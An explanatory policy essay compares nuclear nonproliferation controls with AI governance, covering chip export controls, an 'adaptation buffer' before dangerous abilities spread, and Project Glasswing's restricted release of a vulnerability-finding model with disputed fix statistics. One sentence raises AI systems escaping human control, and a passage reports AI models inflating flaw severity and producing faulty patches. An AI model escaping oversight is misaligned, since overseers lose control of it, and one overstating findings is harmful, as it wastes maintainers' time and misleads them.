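A few visits were evidently not enough to spread safe practices. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory hosted Chinese scientists in 1978. Its former director Harold Agnew, who had pushed for the first coded locks, later toured China's nuclear test site. Hecker, also a former director of Los Alamos, thinks cooperation did help China build a modern system of nuclear regulation and secure its nuclear materials. So the United States helped China with some kinds of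 nuclear safety but refused to help with the weapons themselves.

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but politics could explain much of the pattern. In the 1990s Russia was poor and fairly friendly, and Americans feared that its weapons might go missing. They were also increasingly worried about Chinese spying at their own laboratories. Four cases are too few to show how much contact between the engineers mattered by itself.

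Help with safety can also encourage riskier behaviour. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over their launch. If a lock cut the risk from each ready weapon by 60%, but the country then kept three times as many weapons ready, the total risk would rise by 20% (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). Competing AI companies could similarly offset the benefit of safety research by taking more risks.

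### Which AI safety methods to share

Ding's cases suggest that careful AI developers can spread simple practices just by publishing them, as Anthropic did with its safety framework. A system that monitors a model for misuse is harder to share. As with a modern warhead lock, engineers have to fit it to a particular model, and they may have to reveal how that model works.

AI poses a problem that the locks on bombs didn't, because many methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that get better ratings. The same method can train a model to support freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases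 inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips.

RAND therefore prefers to start with non-technical subjects, such as which abilities should count as red lines and how companies should report accidents. The United States might also learn something, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the technical methods anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

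This caution has a drawback, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and people everywhere use them. Filters against biological weapons seem like good candidates to share, since they add little to what a model can do. They would protect the services that companies run themselves, but not downloaded copies of the models.

### Controlling bomb fuel

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bomb material is physically hard to produce, though the controls also took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium can sustain a nuclear explosion, and raising that share to about 90% usually takes thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin to separate heavier from lighter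 atoms. Reactors make plutonium, but separating it from used fuel takes a heavily shielded plant.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the promise partly by keeping accounts:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

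If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 250 kg and ends with 540 kg, then 10 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. This kind of accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1%, inspectors could miss a loss of 80 kg, so they also rely on cameras and seals.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to sell sensitive equipment only under conditions such as inspection.

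In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Dalton (2026) describes an American policy that relied on security alliances and domestic law as well as controls on fuel, so the controls don't explain all of its success. West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because they had American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for defence, to give up weapons work. Kennedy was also warning about the spread of weapons rather than forecasting it carefully. But the fuel bottleneck gave the other pressures time to work, because building a fuel plant takes years and other countries may notice.

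Inspectors could still miss what a government didn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Since 1997 the IAEA has been able to inspect more widely, but only in countries that agree to this.

### The Khan network

The best-known failure of the supplier rules began in the 1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that was helping to develop centrifuges. He took designs home and used them, along with many parts from European companies, to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Malaysian factory made some of the parts, and middlemen in Dubai arranged shipments.

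In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which agreed to give up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. By then his network had been selling for more than 15 years. Like the Chinese drone makers, it had supplied buyers that established sellers had turned away.

Khan's customers still couldn't build bombs quickly. Libya never got a working enrichment plant, and North Korea made its first bomb, tested in 2006, with plutonium from its own reactor. A buyer of stolen centrifuge designs still has to build the machines, get them running and wait for them to produce fuel, whereas someone with a stolen AI model only needs enough computers to run it.

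### Advanced chips

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear bomb fuel. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The United States has restricted sales of the chips to China since October 2022. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

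Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium. Chip controls can realistically limit how many organisations build the largest clusters, but they can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement. The computing power needed for a given AI ability also falls every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

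A simple formula shows how much time chip controls might buy:

delay = *h* × log₂(*r*)

If controls leave a rival with an eighth of the leader's computing power, better algorithms must cut the computing power needed for an ability in half three times before the rival can catch up. If each halving takes nine months, the delay is 27 months, but if each takes three months, it is only nine. The rival can shorten the wait by training on the leader's outputs, or skip it if someone publishes the leader's model weights.

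Evidence from 2026 suggests that the controls have delayed Chinese developers only briefly. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed models.

This is a poor test of what strict controls could do, because the actual controls had gaps and kept changing. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Without any controls, Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely or been able to serve many more customers.

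Toner told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was very little agreement on what the controls were for. That makes it hard to judge whether they have worked. A three-month lag is a failure if the aim was to keep China from getting a dangerous ability, but it may be a modest success if the aim was to slow a rival during a race.

American companies argue that China will sell chips to anyone the United States refuses, as it did with drones. Toner and Wiblin discussed a reported deal to supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and rejected this argument because China couldn't make chips like those. While that remains true, refusing to sell chips should be more effective than refusing to sell drones was.

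Inspection is the part of the nuclear system that AI most clearly lacks. Toner thinks features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, but that this would take much more technical work. Inspectors would also have to find out how a cluster was being used, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one.

### Time to prepare

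Even if a dangerous ability is going to spread, the capability lag gives people time to prepare. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when experts can clearly see that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. Better forecasts make it start earlier, and delays to open releases make it end later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for putting more effort into adaptation, because limiting access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

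Suppose a clear forecast comes three months before the leading laboratory's model gains an ability, and open-weight models gain it four months after that. The buffer is seven months. If hospitals need a year to secure their computers, they will be exposed for five months even if they start as soon as the forecast comes.

Toner suggests using the buffer period to train the operators of power grids and other essential services, build new defensive tools and plan for recovery after a large attack. For biology, the suggestions include broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better detection of outbreaks. These could take years, and in 2025 Toner thought the buffer period for known pathogens had already begun.

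Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already downloaded better at hacking. Toner is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic put the idea into practice with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to organisations that would use it to secure important software, starting with about 50 partners. Anthropic announced about 150 more on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

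The first partners therefore had a nine-week head start over ordinary customers and a longer one over people who wanted to avoid Anthropic's safeguards. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, identifies GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model that reached the same threshold. Its developer published the weights about five months after Glasswing began.

Companies that could fix their own code used the time well. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Business customers using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

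Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. The table gives the figures Anthropic (2026) published for its own scans of this software.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed them | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed them as real | 6,009 |
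| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. It also had many confirmed flaws that it didn't yet have the capacity to report.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, fewer than Anthropic counted. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count.

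KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to the use of different records. VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers released, even if they never answered the report. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, so both understate what the project achieved. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

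VulnCheck's complaint that fixes have almost stopped also depends on which record one uses. The ledger's total rose by only 15 between early September and 2 November, but Anthropic's other count rose by 208 in about eight weeks, from the 421 fixes that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws. Some of those reports are false alarms, but open-weight models are only months behind, and people aren't protected until they install the fixes.

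### Why fixing is slow

People still do most of the checking and repairing. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Anthropic's May update, and some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

Many reports also exaggerated the danger. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. Checking false reports leaves people less time to fix real flaws.

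AI can't yet be trusted to patch software flaws alone. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the software behaved. Simpler flaws may be easier to patch, but a bad patch can be worse than none if it makes a maintainer think the flaw is fixed.

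So the buffer worked best for organisations with paid engineers and control over their own code. Anthropic has offered some help to the rest, including support for a foundation project that helps maintainers sort through reports. In this case, adding skilled people to fix flaws would probably help more than a longer head start for finding them.

### Whether the restriction was worth it

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues against restricting such models. He says defenders gain more than attackers from access to the best models because they outnumber attackers, control the software and can check it before release. Attackers also tend to avoid closed models because the developers monitor them. This is a good argument against a long restriction, but it is less persuasive against a nine-week restriction that let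 the makers of widely used software get access first.

Lambert at first thought that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without causing obvious chaos. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but the number could also be that low because maintainers fixed the flaws in time.

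A wave of serious flaws in October made Lambert less sure. The worst was in PHP, a programming language many websites run on, and it let an attacker take over the computer behind any site that hadn't updated. Researchers had found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the secret got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had decided to ship the fix early, said his team heard on a Friday only that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw themselves that night.
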